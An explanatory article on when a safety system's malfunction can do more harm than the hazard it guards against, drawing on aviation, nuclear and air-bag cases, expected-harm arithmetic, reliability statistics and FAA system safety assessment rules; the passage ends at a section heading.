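# When a Safety System's Malfunction Is Worse Than the Hazard It Guards Against

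## What a protective function is and how it can cause harm

A protective function acts automatically to prevent or limit harm from a particular hazard. Smoke detectors, circuit breakers and air bags perform such functions, as do systems in airliners, power stations and implanted heart devices. Engineers add them because a person may be asleep, too slow or mistaken when action is needed. But a protective function can also act at the wrong moment, and this sometimes does more damage than the hazard would have done.

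When the engine of a single-engine light aircraft overheats, the pilot usually has time to throttle back and land. Suppose the builder adds a device that automatically stops the engine when the oil temperature passes a limit. If the temperature sensor fails a few seconds after take-off, the device stops a healthy engine when the aircraft is too low to glide back to the runway. The device guards against a rare, survivable problem but can cause a fatal one. The best-known real example is MCAS, the software on the Boeing 737 MAX that pushed the nose down on false sensor readings before two fatal crashes in 2018 and 2019.

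A hazard is a condition that can lead to harm, such as a pan of hot oil or an overheating engine. A demand is an occasion when the hazard arises and the protective function is needed. Severity is how bad the harm is, and probability is how likely it is over a stated period of use, such as a flight hour or a year. Risk combines the two, most simply by multiplying them. An accident that kills two people and has a one-in-1,000 chance of happening each year carries a risk of 0.002 deaths a year. So does an accident that kills 200 and has a one-in-100,000 chance. The product allows comparison between harms of very different sizes, though it doesn't reflect that many people would fear the larger accident more.

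### Three kinds of harm

Failure to act, which assessors also call loss of function, means that the function does nothing when it is needed. If a smoke detector has a flat battery, it stays silent during a fire, and the family is roughly as safe as it would have been with no detector. The family may be slightly less safe, because people who trust a detector may be more careless with candles, but a failure to act usually removes a benefit without adding a new danger.

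Unneeded action, when a protective function acts without a demand, adds a new hazard. Engineers also call it spurious, inadvertent or uncommanded activation. Burnt toast sets off a smoke detector, and everyone goes outside for ten minutes. A sprinkler head cracks in a library with no fire, and the water ruins the books. These mishaps differ in the function's authority, meaning how far and how hard it can move the controls or the machine. A detector can only make a noise, but even noise can do harm. The sociologist Charles Perrow pointed out in *Normal Accident at Three Mile Island* (1981) that alarms always outnumber real accidents, so operators grow used to explaining them away.

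Unlike the other types, harmful correct action involves no malfunction. The function responds to a real demand as its designers intended, but the action itself injures someone or makes matters worse. For example, a sprinkler that opens over a vat of burning oil can scatter the oil. *Normal Accidents* (Perrow, 1999) describes the same effect aboard the Dauntless Colocotronis, a tanker that scraped a sunken wreck in the Mississippi. The crew turned hoses on the fire that followed, perhaps not realising that oil was burning, and the water spread the oil and broke it into finer, more flammable particles. People operated the hoses, but an automatic system built on the same assumption would have done no better. More reliable parts would not prevent this kind of harm, so the designers have to change what the function does.

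Specialists in safety standards recognise all three. In *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems*, Adler and Klaes (2022) treat omission as the obvious danger in a protection mechanism, then add that a shutdown in the wrong situation can be dangerous. They also warn that behaviour may match its specification and still be unsafe in a case nobody foresaw. For example, a mobile robot's evasive manoeuvre may not suit a type of moving object that its engineers never considered.

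The kinds of harm also need different measures. For the strictest grade of safety function, Adler and Klaes give a target of one failure per 10,000 to 100,000 demands. A rate per demand makes sense for failure to act, but it cannot measure unneeded action, which by definition happens without a demand and can occur in any hour that the machine is running. A car driven for 5,000 hours may have one serious crash or none, so its air bag has at most one chance to fail when needed and 5,000 hours in which to go off by itself.

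### Three versions of the claim

The complaint that a safety device is worse than the danger it guards against can mean at least three things, and it may be true of a device in one sense but not in another.

Under the severity version, a function is unjustified if its worst malfunction is worse than the hazard. This rules out the engine cut-off, since a dead engine just after take-off is worse than a hot one. The rule is attractive because nobody has to estimate the probability of a rare failure, and such estimates are often poor. However, it gives a malfunction expected once in ten million years the same weight as one expected every year.

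Under the expected-harm version, a protective function is unjustified if it causes more total harm than it prevents. The result depends heavily on rates, and each function has a break-even rate of unneeded action at which the harm it causes equals the harm it prevents.

Under the alternatives version, even a function with a favourable total is unjustified if another remedy gives the protection with less new risk. That remedy may be a better function or no function at all. Adler and Klaes explain that ISO 12100, a general standard for machinery, already ranks remedies in a similar way. Designers should first remove or limit the hazard, for instance by choosing a weaker motor or avoiding sharp edges, then add protection mechanisms, and use warning signs last. A machine too weak to hurt anyone doesn't need a sensor to stop it, which avoids the risk of a false reading.

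### Where the idea comes from

The expected-harm and alternatives versions both have roots in policy analysis. Graham and Wiener, in *Risk versus Risk* (1995), collected cases in which a measure against one danger made another worse. Wiener (1998), in *Managing the Iatrogenic Risks of Risk Management*, restated their scheme with a comparison to medicine, where "iatrogenic" means caused by treatment. A target risk is the danger a measure is meant to reduce, and a countervailing risk is a danger it creates or increases. As a medical example of countervailing risk, Wiener cites a review of more than 30,000 New York hospital records that found care-induced harm in 3.7% of stays.

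Air bags were his main engineering example, and they test the three versions well. By the official American count that Wiener reports, driver-side bags had saved 1,500 lives by 1997 and killed 19 drivers, while passenger-side bags had saved 164 lives and killed 32 children. Both pass the expected-harm version, but driver-side bags saved about 79 lives for every person they killed, and passenger-side bags saved only about five. Under the severity version, the answer depends on the occupant and the crash. A child could survive a minor collision but may not survive the bag, whereas for an adult in a violent collision the crash is the lethal danger.

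The passenger bag fares worse under the alternatives version. Wiener observes that weakening or disconnecting it would save some children but lose some adults, which only shifts the harm from one group to the other. A "smart" bag could save more of both, and he calls such a remedy "risk-superior". But in 1997 the smart bag had yet to be developed, and it could protect nobody until it was. Anyone who uses the alternatives version as a rule therefore has to specify when the better remedy will be ready and at what cost.

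Wiener concluded that regulators should seek the largest gap between the risk they remove and the risk they add, while also counting the cost of the analysis, rather than forbid every countervailing risk or ignore them all. He thought that American risk regulation had almost surely done more good than harm overall. He cautioned that his examples proved only that such trade-offs are common, and that some of the claimed ones were no doubt exaggerated.

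Scott Sagan, a political scientist, came to a related problem from nuclear security. After the attacks of September 2001 many experts wanted more guards at American nuclear sites, and Sagan (2004), in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, argued that extra guards could raise the very risk they were hired to reduce. Norman (2004), in *With safety and security, more can be less*, sets out Sagan's three reasons with homelier examples:

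- Backups may share a weakness, which engineers call a common-mode problem. A DC-10 airliner had redundant hydraulic lines, but all three ran through one part of the fuselage, and an accident that destroyed that part took them all.
- People shirk when they know that others are checking. More than 100 people reviewed NASA's Genesis spacecraft, which crashed, apparently because someone had installed switches upside down.
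- People take back the safety margin as speed or convenience. Perrow had noticed this too: an example from *Normal Accidents* is that better truck brakes did not bring down the number of accidents, because drivers who trusted their brakes drove faster.

Norman adds that conscientious workers will bypass a safeguard that keeps them from doing their work, for example by propping a locked door open with a waste basket.

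The evidence for these mechanisms is mixed. Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, simulated adding guards to a simple security system, and the results supported two of Sagan's three hypotheses. Bunn, in *Thinking about how many guards will do the job*, replied that the argument shows only that the number of guards needs careful thought, and that more guards might still bring a substantial benefit. That seems right, and it applies well beyond guards. Most of these mechanisms reduce the protection a device gives without themselves injuring anyone. They are a reason to lower the estimated benefit in the expected-harm calculation, which is a weaker claim than saying the device kills people.

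Perrow makes a stronger charge in *Normal Accidents*, first published in 1984, which concerns systems with two properties. Their parts interact in ways that nobody planned or can quickly understand, which Perrow calls interactive complexity, and they are tightly coupled, so a disturbance spreads before anyone can isolate it. In such a system, safety equipment may make a disturbance worse, because for a while no one knows what the problem is. Adding more equipment adds more parts that can interact. Perrow borrows this point from E. W. Hagen, an editor of the journal *Nuclear Safety*, who traced common-mode failures to added complexity, much of which engineers had introduced to prevent such failures. Precautions may thus create new categories of accident. Perrow counts Chernobyl as a case because tests of a new safety system helped cause the meltdown. In a 1981 article, though, he grants that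 safety systems help prevent accidents and limit catastrophes, while complaining that they cannot keep up with the complexity.

### The Fermi 1 accident

*Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) illustrates Perrow's argument with the October 1966 accident at Fermi 1, a reactor near Newport, Michigan, cooled by liquid sodium. The nuclear safety writer Dave Lochbaum gives the fullest short account of the accident.

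Lochbaum (2016) writes in *Nuclear Plant Accidents* that, late in the design, someone worried that fuel from a melting core would collect at the bottom of the vessel and restart the chain reaction there. The designers added a cone of metal pieces at the bottom to spread out any falling fuel and help turn the incoming sodium upward through the core. They covered the cone with six thin zirconium plates to shield it from the heat of the molten fuel. A monthly project report, *Compilation of Current Technical Experience at Enrico Fermi Atomic Power Plant* (Costello, 1968), gives the thickness of the plates as 0.040 inches, about a millimetre. Three screws held each plate.

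Two of the plates tore loose and the sodium carried them upward. One came to rest against the underside of the core and, according to Lochbaum's *Meltdown Proof* (2013), blocked about 97% of the coolant flow to two fuel assemblies. There had been warnings in June 1966, when sodium was leaving some assemblies at temperatures 20 to 25% higher than expected. By August the excess was 40 to 47%. The staff suspected faulty thermometers, the habit of mind that Perrow describes, and moved four assemblies to new positions to find out. They restarted the reactor on October 4. The next afternoon, with power at about 15%, radiation alarms sounded and the operators shut it down. About 40% of one blocked assembly and 25% of the other had melted.

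News reports blamed a beer can. Engineers identified the object as a zirconium plate only in January 1968, and Costello records that flow tests "reasonably confirmed" that it could have starved the two assemblies of coolant. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Fermi, Unit 1* page states that no abnormal release reached the environment and that the reactor restarted three years and nine months after the accident. (Dulac and colleagues are mistaken in saying that the accident disabled it permanently.)

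The harm from the zirconium plate resembles the harm from an unneeded protective action, because the safety feature itself caused it when there was no demand. The plate is not strictly a protective function, though, because it does not sense or act.

Under the severity version of the claim, the plates would probably have been acceptable, because they were there in case the whole core melted and they caused only the partial melting of two assemblies. A worse blockage may have been possible, but the designers had not imagined a plate coming loose at all, so they could hardly have estimated how severe the result would be. The expected-harm version works better here. Lochbaum reports that the owners did not replace the missing plates, because later analysis found that a complete loss of coolant flow, the event the plates were there for, was impossible. If that analysis was correct, the plates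 had no harm to prevent, so any harm they caused outweighed their benefit.

Lochbaum believes that a design review could have prevented the accident by asking what would happen if a liner broke loose. That is easy to say in hindsight, but it is an ordinary question to ask about a thin sheet of metal in a fast stream of liquid. Dulac and colleagues object to Perrow's pessimism as a whole. They argue that he considers only one way to make a system safer, adding redundant equipment, when the most effective methods remove hazards or simplify the design. Later sodium-cooled reactors give them some support. According to the engineer Nick Touran (2022), most fuel assemblies since Fermi 1 have had coolant inlets with holes in the sides, which a loose plate cannot easily cover.

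## Weighing prevented harm against caused harm

Five quantities decide whether a protective function prevents more harm than it causes:

- *d*, the number of demands per hour of operation
- *q*, the chance that the function fails to act on a demand
- *b*, the average harm that the function averts when it acts on a demand
- *m*, the number of unneeded actions per hour
- *c*, the average harm that an unneeded action causes

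Harm can mean deaths, injuries or money, provided that *b* and *c* use the same unit.

In an average hour the hazard arises *d* times. The function acts on a share 1 − *q* of those demands and averts *b* each time, so it prevents d(1 − q)b of harm. In the same hour it acts *m* times without need, and each of those actions does harm *c*. Subtracting one from the other gives the net benefit per hour:

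net benefit = d(1 − q)b − mc

The function breaks even when the two terms are equal. Solving for *m* gives the break-even rate:

break-even rate = d(1 − q)b / c

A failure to act can at worst reduce the first term, prevented harm, to zero, but the second term, caused harm, has no such limit. Unneeded action also doesn't become rarer when the hazard does, because *d* multiplies only the prevented harm.

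In *On the reliability of Monitored Systems*, the computer scientist John Rushby gives a sum of the same form for a simple monitor that can shut down a more complex system. He adds the loss from missed failures to the loss from needless shutdowns, each multiplied by its rate. He calculates the rate of needless shutdowns as the chance that the monitor contains a relevant fault, times how often a faulty monitor would misfire, plus an allowance for anything the monitor shares with the system it watches. That allowance matters a great deal when both rely on the same sensor.

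A function can do harm even when it works correctly, and that harm lowers *b*. Suppose an average of 0.1 people would die per demand without the function, and 0.02 die when it acts as designed. Then *b* is 0.08, and the break-even rate falls by a fifth. American passenger air bags also lost about a fifth of their benefit this way, if all the children in Wiener's count died from bags that fired in real collisions. When the correct action does more harm than the hazard, *b* is negative and the function does net harm even if it never malfunctions.

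Designers can sometimes recover part of *b* by adding a second action. Todd and Kwiatkowski (2016), in *Risk and Machine Protection for Stored Magnetic and Beam Energies*, describe an example from the Large Hadron Collider, CERN's particle accelerator near Geneva. If someone enters the tunnel during operation, the access system moves metal stoppers into the beam's path. This protects the intruder, but the beam would damage the machine if it hit the stoppers. CERN therefore connected the access system to the equipment that safely dumps the beam.

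The formula assumes that the function leaves the number of demands, *d*, unchanged. If drivers with better brakes drive faster, as Perrow's truck drivers did, *d* rises, and an assessor who uses the new *d* will count the extra emergencies as extra benefit. In such cases it is safer to subtract the estimated total harm with the function from the estimated total harm without it.

### An invented example

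Suppose a commuter aircraft carrying 20 people has a function that protects against a hazard arising once in 10,000 flight hours. Without the function, one demand in ten would kill one person, so *b* is 0.1 deaths. The function fails to act on one demand in 100. When it acts unnecessarily, the crew recovers half the time and everyone on board dies the other half, so *c* is 10 deaths.

The function prevents 0.0001 × 0.99 × 0.1 deaths per hour, which is 9.9 deaths per million hours. Dividing by 10 gives a break-even rate of 0.99 unneeded actions per million hours. The table shows how the balance changes with the two rates.

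| Demands | Unneeded actions | Deaths prevented per million hours | Deaths caused per million hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 hours | 1 in 10 million hours | 9.9 | 1 |
| 1 in 10,000 hours | 1 in 1 million hours | 9.9 | 10 |
| 1 in 10,000 hours | 1 in 100,000 hours | 9.9 | 100 |
| 1 in 10 million hours | 1 in 10 million hours | 0.0099 | 1 |
| 1 in 10 million hours | 1 in 1 billion hours | 0.0099 | 0.01 |

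An unneeded action here is 100 times as deadly as the hazard. If it happens once in 10 million hours, the function still saves about ten people for each one it kills, but at once in 100,000 hours it kills about ten for each one it saves. If demands become a thousand times rarer, the break-even rate for unneeded actions falls a thousandfold, to about one in a billion hours. The zirconium plates at Fermi 1 are the limiting case, since the demand rate *d* was probably zero.

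The severity version of the claim therefore fails as a general rule, because it rules out this function at every rate of malfunction, including rates at which it saves many lives. Rearranging the formula shows that a function does net good only while the number of unneeded actions per successful action stays below b/c, which in the example is one unneeded action per 100 successful ones. The severity version does give the right answer when unneeded actions are at least as frequent as successful ones and each does more harm on average than a successful action averts, because the function must then do net harm.

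The rule is therefore a fair warning about functions that guard against very rare events, since a sensor may well fail more often than the event occurs. But the rule can be too lenient. A malfunction half as harmful as the hazard still causes net harm if it happens three times as often as a successful action.

At the Large Hadron Collider, the balance is reversed. In *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics*, Sakharov (2026) separates failures that could stop a needed protective action from those that trigger an unneeded one, and finds that the second kind mainly reduce operating time. According to Todd and Kwiatkowski, an uncontrolled release of magnet energy once closed CERN's accelerators for over a year. If each unneeded shutdown lost ten hours (an invented figure), preventing one such closure would save more time than 800 unneeded shutdowns would lose. Engineers still can't ignore *m*.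 Todd and Kwiatkowski point out that a machine with very little tolerance for abnormal conditions may be safe but seldom available, and Sakharov adds that frequent needless interventions can hide genuine faults.

A stricter trigger, or a rule that two sensors must agree, makes unneeded action rarer (lower *m*) but failure to act more likely (higher *q*). In the invented example, raising *q* from 0.01 to 0.1 would lead to 0.9 more deaths per million hours. If the same change halved *m* from one in 100,000 hours to one in 200,000, it would prevent 50 deaths from unneeded action over the same period.

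Restricting a safety system to limit the harm it might cause can also stop it from acting when it is needed. In February 2005 two engines of an Airbus A340 stopped over Europe because the tanks that fed them had run dry, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. A separate computer could detect low fuel, but the aircraft's warning system ignored that computer's alarm unless both main fuel computers had failed, perhaps to avoid false alarms. Rushby lists the incident as a failure to act.

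Under the expected-harm version, as in the formula, the function is unjustified when *m* exceeds the break-even rate. This is correct by definition as a test of total harm, so any objection must be to using total harm as the measure. Sakharov builds a similar sum from the probability and severity of each outcome, but warns that rare events with very severe consequences may need separate treatment. He also notes that an assessor cannot calculate an average from severity ranks such as "minor" and "major". The sum also counts every death equally, even when the function harms different people from those it protects.

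### Why the rates are hard to know

If a function runs for *T* hours without an unneeded action, *m* may still be above zero. If *m* is constant, the chance of such a record is e^(−mT), which is about 5% when *m* is 3/T and lower for higher rates, so statisticians treat 3/T as a 95% upper bound on *m*. A technical report from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory gives the equivalent for separate pass-or-fail tests: (1 − f)^n = 1 − γ, where *n* is the number of tests, all without failure, *f* is the upper bound on the failure rate and γ is the confidence. With 95% confidence and many tests, *f* is close to 3/n.

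A thousand clean hours show only that *m* is probably below one in 333 hours. For the invented aircraft, showing that *m* is below one in a million takes about three million clean hours. A thousand aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year could log that many in a year, but people would already be flying in them. If demands came once in 10 million hours, the same fleet would need about a thousand years to log enough clean hours.

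The bound holds only under strict conditions. *Littlewood and Rushby’s Approach Through Specialist Architecture*, a chapter on evaluating safety-critical software, discusses the guidance in IEC 61508, an industrial standard for safety electronics. Nearly 500,000 hours without failure give 99% confidence in a failure rate of one in 100,000 hours, the least demanding level that the standard recognises for critical hardware. The software must stay exactly the same throughout, because strictly speaking an update sets *T* back to zero. The conditions must also match those of future use, and the testers must notice every failure. The chapter concludes that the guidance is almost entirely inapplicable to most software.

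Even generous test programmes cannot measure very low failure rates. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. On average, a single test unit would run for about 1.14 million years before its first failure. With 10,000 units, the first failure would still take 114 years on average, and they thought budgets would rarely allow more than ten units.

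Bayesian statistics, which starts from an observer's prior beliefs, leads to a similar conclusion. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, showed that an observer with no prior view who sees a system run for *T* hours without failure should put the chance of another *T* failure-free hours at 50%. To expect an even chance of a billion failure-free hours, the observer must already have seen a billion. A strong prior belief can make up for less testing, but then nearly all the confidence comes from the belief. Someone who wants to claim a median time to failure of a million hours after 1,000 hours of failure-free testing must more or less believe that figure before the test begins.

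They then asked whether other evidence could justify such a belief:

- Finding and fixing faults brings diminishing returns, because frequent faults show up first. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in some 5,000 years of running. A fix can also introduce a new fault.
- A good record for the development method helps only a little. If the method has succeeded ten times out of ten, an observer with no prior view should still allow a one-in-12 chance that the next product falls short.
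- Separate teams can write separate versions of a program, but the versions tend to fail on the same difficult inputs.
- A mathematical proof applies to a description of the product and its surroundings, and the description may be wrong.

Combining these kinds of evidence improves confidence, but not dramatically, according to Littlewood and Strigini. They argued that nobody can show in advance that a particular complex program is very reliable, but they did not rule out that such programs could exist.

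Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, found that their basic message still held after two decades. Faster computers had made much longer simulated tests possible, which shifted the doubt to whether the test equipment could be trusted. They also corrected readers who thought they had set a fixed numerical limit, explaining that the level anyone can demonstrate depends on the system and the evidence. That level may be much higher for simple functions than for complex ones, and many protective functions are simple.

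Even a long record may be difficult to interpret. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, consider a monitor that can intervene in an automated car's driving. If the car brakes and no crash follows, the braking may have prevented one or been needless. An analyst has to reconstruct what would have happened otherwise, and the answer depends on the model used. Mistakes here distort *d*, *b* and *m* together, because counting a needless stop as a rescue adds to the apparent benefit and hides a malfunction.

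Some records list a monitor's failures without separating missed dangers from false interventions. Salako and Muhammad show that such data can lead assessors to dangerously optimistic claims even when they try to be cautious. In their worked example, there are two false interventions in 50,000 decisions. Even at that low rate, a monitor making ten decisions a second would intervene falsely about every 42 minutes if its errors were independent.

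*c* depends on how often people recover in time. In the invented example, the crew saves the aircraft after half of the unneeded actions. If the crew saved it 19 times in 20, *c* would fall from 10 deaths to 1 and the break-even rate would rise tenfold. If the crew never saved it, *c* would be 20. The estimate of human performance can therefore matter as much as hardware reliability, and it is usually harder to test because a pilot in a simulator may half expect something to go wrong.

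The formula also uses averages, which can mislead when demands and malfunctions have a common cause. An event that creates a demand may also damage the function that should respond, making *q* higher in real emergencies than in tests. Sakharov gives a formula for two protective barriers that shows how large this effect can be. If each barrier fails on one demand in 100, independently of the other, both fail on one demand in 10,000. A shared cause that defeats both once in 1,000 demands would increase the rate of joint failure elevenfold.

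Unneeded action can also come at the worst time. In May 1997, American Airlines Flight 903, an Airbus A300, stalled and rolled sharply. A monitor treated roll rates above 40 degrees per second as a sign of faulty data, so it triggered an automatic reset even though the roll rates were real. The reset blanked the main instrument displays while the pilots were trying to recover. Rushby classes it as a failure of commission, his term for unneeded action. The same reset might have been a nuisance on a calm flight. An assessor who averaged *c* over all flight hours would have badly underestimated it, because the monitor was set off by the same conditions in which the pilots most needed their instruments.

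### Deciding with bounds

An assessor who cannot find the true values may still be able to bound them. The cautious method is to use the lowest plausible values of *d* and *b* and the highest of *q*, *m* and *c*. If the function still does net good with these values, the assessor doesn't need the exact ones.

For the invented aircraft, suppose that demands occur between once in 20,000 hours and once in 5,000 hours, *q* is at most 0.05, and *b* is between 0.05 and 0.2 deaths. The assessor has little confidence in estimates of crew recovery, so sets the upper limit of *c* at 20, the number of people on board. The pessimistic break-even rate is about one unneeded action in 8.4 million hours. With the most favourable values, which are one demand in 5,000 hours, a *b* of 0.2, a *q* of zero and a *c* of 5, the break-even rate is one in 125,000 hours.

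The function passes if the upper bound on *m* is below the pessimistic figure and fails if the lower bound is above the favourable figure. Otherwise, the result is undecided. Passing on a clean record alone would take about 25 million hours, so limiting the harm of an unneeded action may be quicker than proving that it is rare.

Researchers have formalized this approach for software failure rates. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) starts with a partial belief, such as 80% confidence that a failure rate is below one in 1,000, and derives the most pessimistic conclusion consistent with that belief and the test results. In *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, Salako and Muhammad (2025) describe the resulting choice as accepting the software only if the worst case is acceptable. They caution that whether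 an assumption is conservative depends on the claim, and that even slight dependence between successive results can have a large effect.

A low estimate of *d* is cautious when deciding whether to install a protective function, but not when deciding whether to leave it out, because the hazard goes on killing people in the meantime. Requiring proof against the worst case makes most sense when the hazard is rare. When it is common, a less reliable function may be good enough. Littlewood and Strigini make this point about robotic surgery, because human surgeons make enough mistakes that a moderately dependable robot would often reduce the risk.

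Several bounds together are also less certain than any one of them. If five bounds each have a 5% chance of being wrong, the chance that at least one is wrong could be as high as 25%.

Another way to act under uncertainty is to limit exposure at first. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) argues that regulators certifying an aircraft type need confidence only in, say, the first six months of a small fleet's operation. Failure-free operation in that period then supports flying a larger fleet for the next six months. This approach is sensible, but a clean record is not enough by itself. By Littlewood and Strigini's arithmetic, if that record were the only evidence, a fleet that doubled its total hours in each period would face an even chance of its first failure every time. The 2014 argument therefore also relies on evidence from development that the software may contain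 no faults.

### Comparing the function with other remedies

The alternatives version of the claim is easy to apply when another remedy prevents as much harm and causes less, because that remedy is better whatever the exact rates. Usually, though, a remedy that causes less harm also prevents less, so the choice depends on the rates.

Suppose designers could reduce the invented function's authority, so that it averts 0.08 deaths per demand instead of 0.1, and an unneeded action kills one person on average instead of ten. The gentler function prevents 7.9 deaths per million hours, compared with 9.9 for the original. If both malfunction equally often, the original is better only when *m* is below about one in 4.5 million hours, and showing that would take nearly 14 million hours without a malfunction. Showing that the gentler function does any net good would take only about 380,000 such hours,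 compared with three million for the original.

This last difference is a practical reason to prefer the gentler design. Littlewood and Strigini argue that anyone who sets a numerical safety requirement should have to show that the product meets it, and in their later article they urge engineers to favour designs that make good evidence easier to collect. A function that would be slightly better only if it achieved a failure rate that can't be proven is a poor choice when a slightly weaker one can be shown to work.

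The comparison should include the harm from waiting for a better system, as with Wiener's smart air bag. Suppose that the fleet flies a million hours a year and the original function malfunctions once in 10 million hours, for a net saving of 8.9 lives a year. A replacement that never acted unnecessarily would save one more life a year. Flying without the original for a year while waiting for the replacement would lose 8.9 lives, about as many as the replacement's advantage would save in nine years, so the owners should install the original now and replace it later. If the original malfunctions once in 100,000 hours, however, it causes a net loss of 90 lives a year, and they should fly without it until something better is ready.

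## What safety assessment rules ask about malfunction

For airliners, aviation authorities set a maximum rate for each possible failure, with lower maximums for failures that have worse effects. Authorities rarely ask a manufacturer to calculate a net benefit like the one above.

The American rule, section 25.1309 of Title 14 of the Code of Federal Regulations, is binding and covers optional as well as required equipment. A manufacturer that adds a safety device no regulation requires must therefore still assess what happens when it malfunctions. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American aircraft, describes one way to comply in its advisory circular AC 25.1309-1B, *System Design and Analysis* (2024), but manufacturers may propose another.

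### The aviation method step by step

A functional hazard assessment starts with a list of everything the aircraft and its systems do. For each function, experienced engineers work out what would happen if the aircraft lost it, and what would happen if it malfunctioned. They do this early in the design, because the effect of a sudden nose-down command doesn't depend on which part produced it.

Loss and malfunction can have very different effects. A thrust reverser directs engine thrust forwards to slow an airliner after landing. If it doesn't work, the pilots still have wheel brakes, but if it deploys in flight it can bring the aircraft down. The FAA's *System Safety Assessments*, the proposal behind the current rule, describes such an accident. In 1991, undetected contamination in a valve combined with a short circuit to deploy a reverser on a Lauda Air Boeing 767, and 223 people died.

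Even complicated equipment can have a short list of failures. The FAA's example is a system that predicts wind shear, a sudden change of wind that can push an aircraft towards the ground. Its software may be complex, but its failures are limited to false alerts, misleading information and no prediction at all. Assessors should also consider how a system normally responds to abnormal outside conditions. This can reveal cases where the system causes harm while working correctly, which a search for broken parts would miss.

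The assessors then put each effect in a severity class, and each class has a maximum allowed rate. The last column shows the usual software grade for each class, from D to A, the strictest.

| Severity class | Typical effect | Maximum rate | Software level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slight extra work for the crew, or discomfort | 1 in 1,000 flight hours | D |
| Major | Significantly smaller safety margin, possibly injuries | 1 in 100,000 | C |
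| Hazardous | Much smaller safety margin, or serious or fatal injury to a few people | 1 in 10 million | B |
| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 1 in 1 billion | A |

These rates are orders of magnitude, so a calculated rate of three in a billion may still pass for a catastrophic effect.

The one-in-a-billion figure goes back to Concorde. In the 1960s British regulators put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and estimated that aircraft systems caused a tenth of them, so they concluded that Concorde's systems should cause fewer than one such accident in 10 million hours. Adding up the risk from every hazard proved impractical, so they assumed that an aircraft had no more than 100 catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share, or one per billion flight hours. The share does not depend on how often the function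 saves lives.

The rule requires catastrophic effects to be rare, and it also forbids designs in which a single failure could cause one. The FAA allows only narrow exceptions to this ban. The ban is the closest the aviation rules come to the severity version of the claim. If one false sensor reading could make a protective function destroy an airliner, the manufacturer has to change the design, however reliable the sensor is.

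Designers usually respond by adding a second channel, and engineers check the result with a fault tree. They write an effect at the top, such as a needless nose-down command, and trace the combinations of failures that could produce it. If both channels must fail to produce the effect, and each fails once in 100,000 hours, the chance of both failing in the same hour is one in 10 billion, provided the failures are independent. The chance is higher if the channels share a weakness. The FAA lists possible shared causes, including a sensor that feeds several systems and overheating cut-outs that disconnect more than one component, so a protective device can also disable the backup.

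A mistake in software or its specification has no failure rate to put in the tree. The severity class instead determines how rigorously the developers must work. For level A software, testers have to show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself.

Manufacturers commonly organise this work using ARP4761A, a 2023 guide from the engineering society SAE International. They assess functions for the whole aircraft and then for each system, turn the severity classes into design requirements, and check the finished design against those requirements.

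### Waiting, timing and pilots

A protective function that fails to act does no harm unless the hazard also arises, and assessors may take this into account. Suppose an uncontrolled cargo fire would destroy an aircraft, and cargo fires start once in 10 million flight hours (an invented rate). If the suppression system fails on one fire in 100, an uncontrolled fire occurs once in a billion flight hours. This calculation could justify unreliable equipment when the hazard is rare, so the FAA adds that any single failure that disables such a system should meet the standard for a major failure.

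Unneeded action gets no such discount. Assessors classify it by its effect alone, since it needs no fire. (For stick pushers, which push the nose down before a stall, separate guidance sets limits for both failing to act and acting wrongly.)

A function that rarely activates can also be broken for months before anyone notices. The FAA wants designers to eliminate hidden faults that could contribute to a hazardous or catastrophic effect. Where that isn't practical, one acceptable approach is to keep the failure rate multiplied by the time between checks below one in 1,000. For example, if a detector fails once in 100,000 hours, crews would have to check it at least every 100 hours.

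Timing matters for unneeded action too. If a false engine shutdown is dangerous only during take-off, averaging the risk over a ten-hour flight makes it look ten times smaller than on a one-hour flight. Assessors must therefore take the chance per flight and treat it as a chance per hour. This solves part of the problem with averages, but it doesn't cover the American Airlines case, in which the emergency itself triggered the reset.

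The rules treat pilots more crudely. The FAA considers it infeasible to quantify crew error. If specialists judge that pilots will recognise a failure and correct it without excessive workload or exceptional skill, the assessors may assume that the pilots will do so. If not, the designers have to change the task or the system. Under the 2024 circular, manufacturers should consult pilots and human factors specialists, and confirm difficult cases with tests.

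In the invented commuter aircraft, the crew recovered from half of the unneeded actions, but this method has no category for recovery that succeeds half the time. If the specialists accept that pilots will recover, the effect might count as major, with a limit of one in 100,000 hours. If they don't, it is catastrophic and the limit is one in a billion hours, which is 10,000 times stricter.

### Why a limit is not a comparison

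No step of the assessment requires anyone to show that the function prevents more harm than it causes. If demands come once in 10,000 hours, the catastrophic limit for the commuter aircraft is about 1,000 times stricter than the break-even rate. A regulator would reject a version that acted needlessly once in 10 million hours, even though it would save about ten people for each one it killed.

The limit can also be too lenient. If the hazard never arose, a function that acted needlessly once in a billion flight hours would still pass, even though it could only do harm. A correctly applied catastrophic limit would keep that harm small. At ten deaths per needless action, the function would cause an average of 0.01 deaths per million flight hours.

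A wrong severity class is the greater danger. If assessors rated the same malfunction as major, the rules would allow one every 100,000 flight hours. At that rate, the function would kill about 100 people per million flight hours and save about ten. Boeing's assessors, for example, rated an unneeded activation of MCAS in the normal flight envelope as major.

It still makes more sense to add a test of net benefit to the limits on malfunction than to replace them. A manufacturer who wants to sell a safety device has an incentive to overestimate how many accidents it will prevent, and nobody can check that estimate before the device enters service. The limits prevent the manufacturer from using hoped-for benefits to justify a dangerous fault.

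The FAA allows designers to suppress an alert, for example during take-off, if telling the crew would be more hazardous than leaving them unaware. Designers should also assess nuisance alerts, and aim to detect as many real failures as possible while minimizing false reports.

### A different bargain for small aeroplanes

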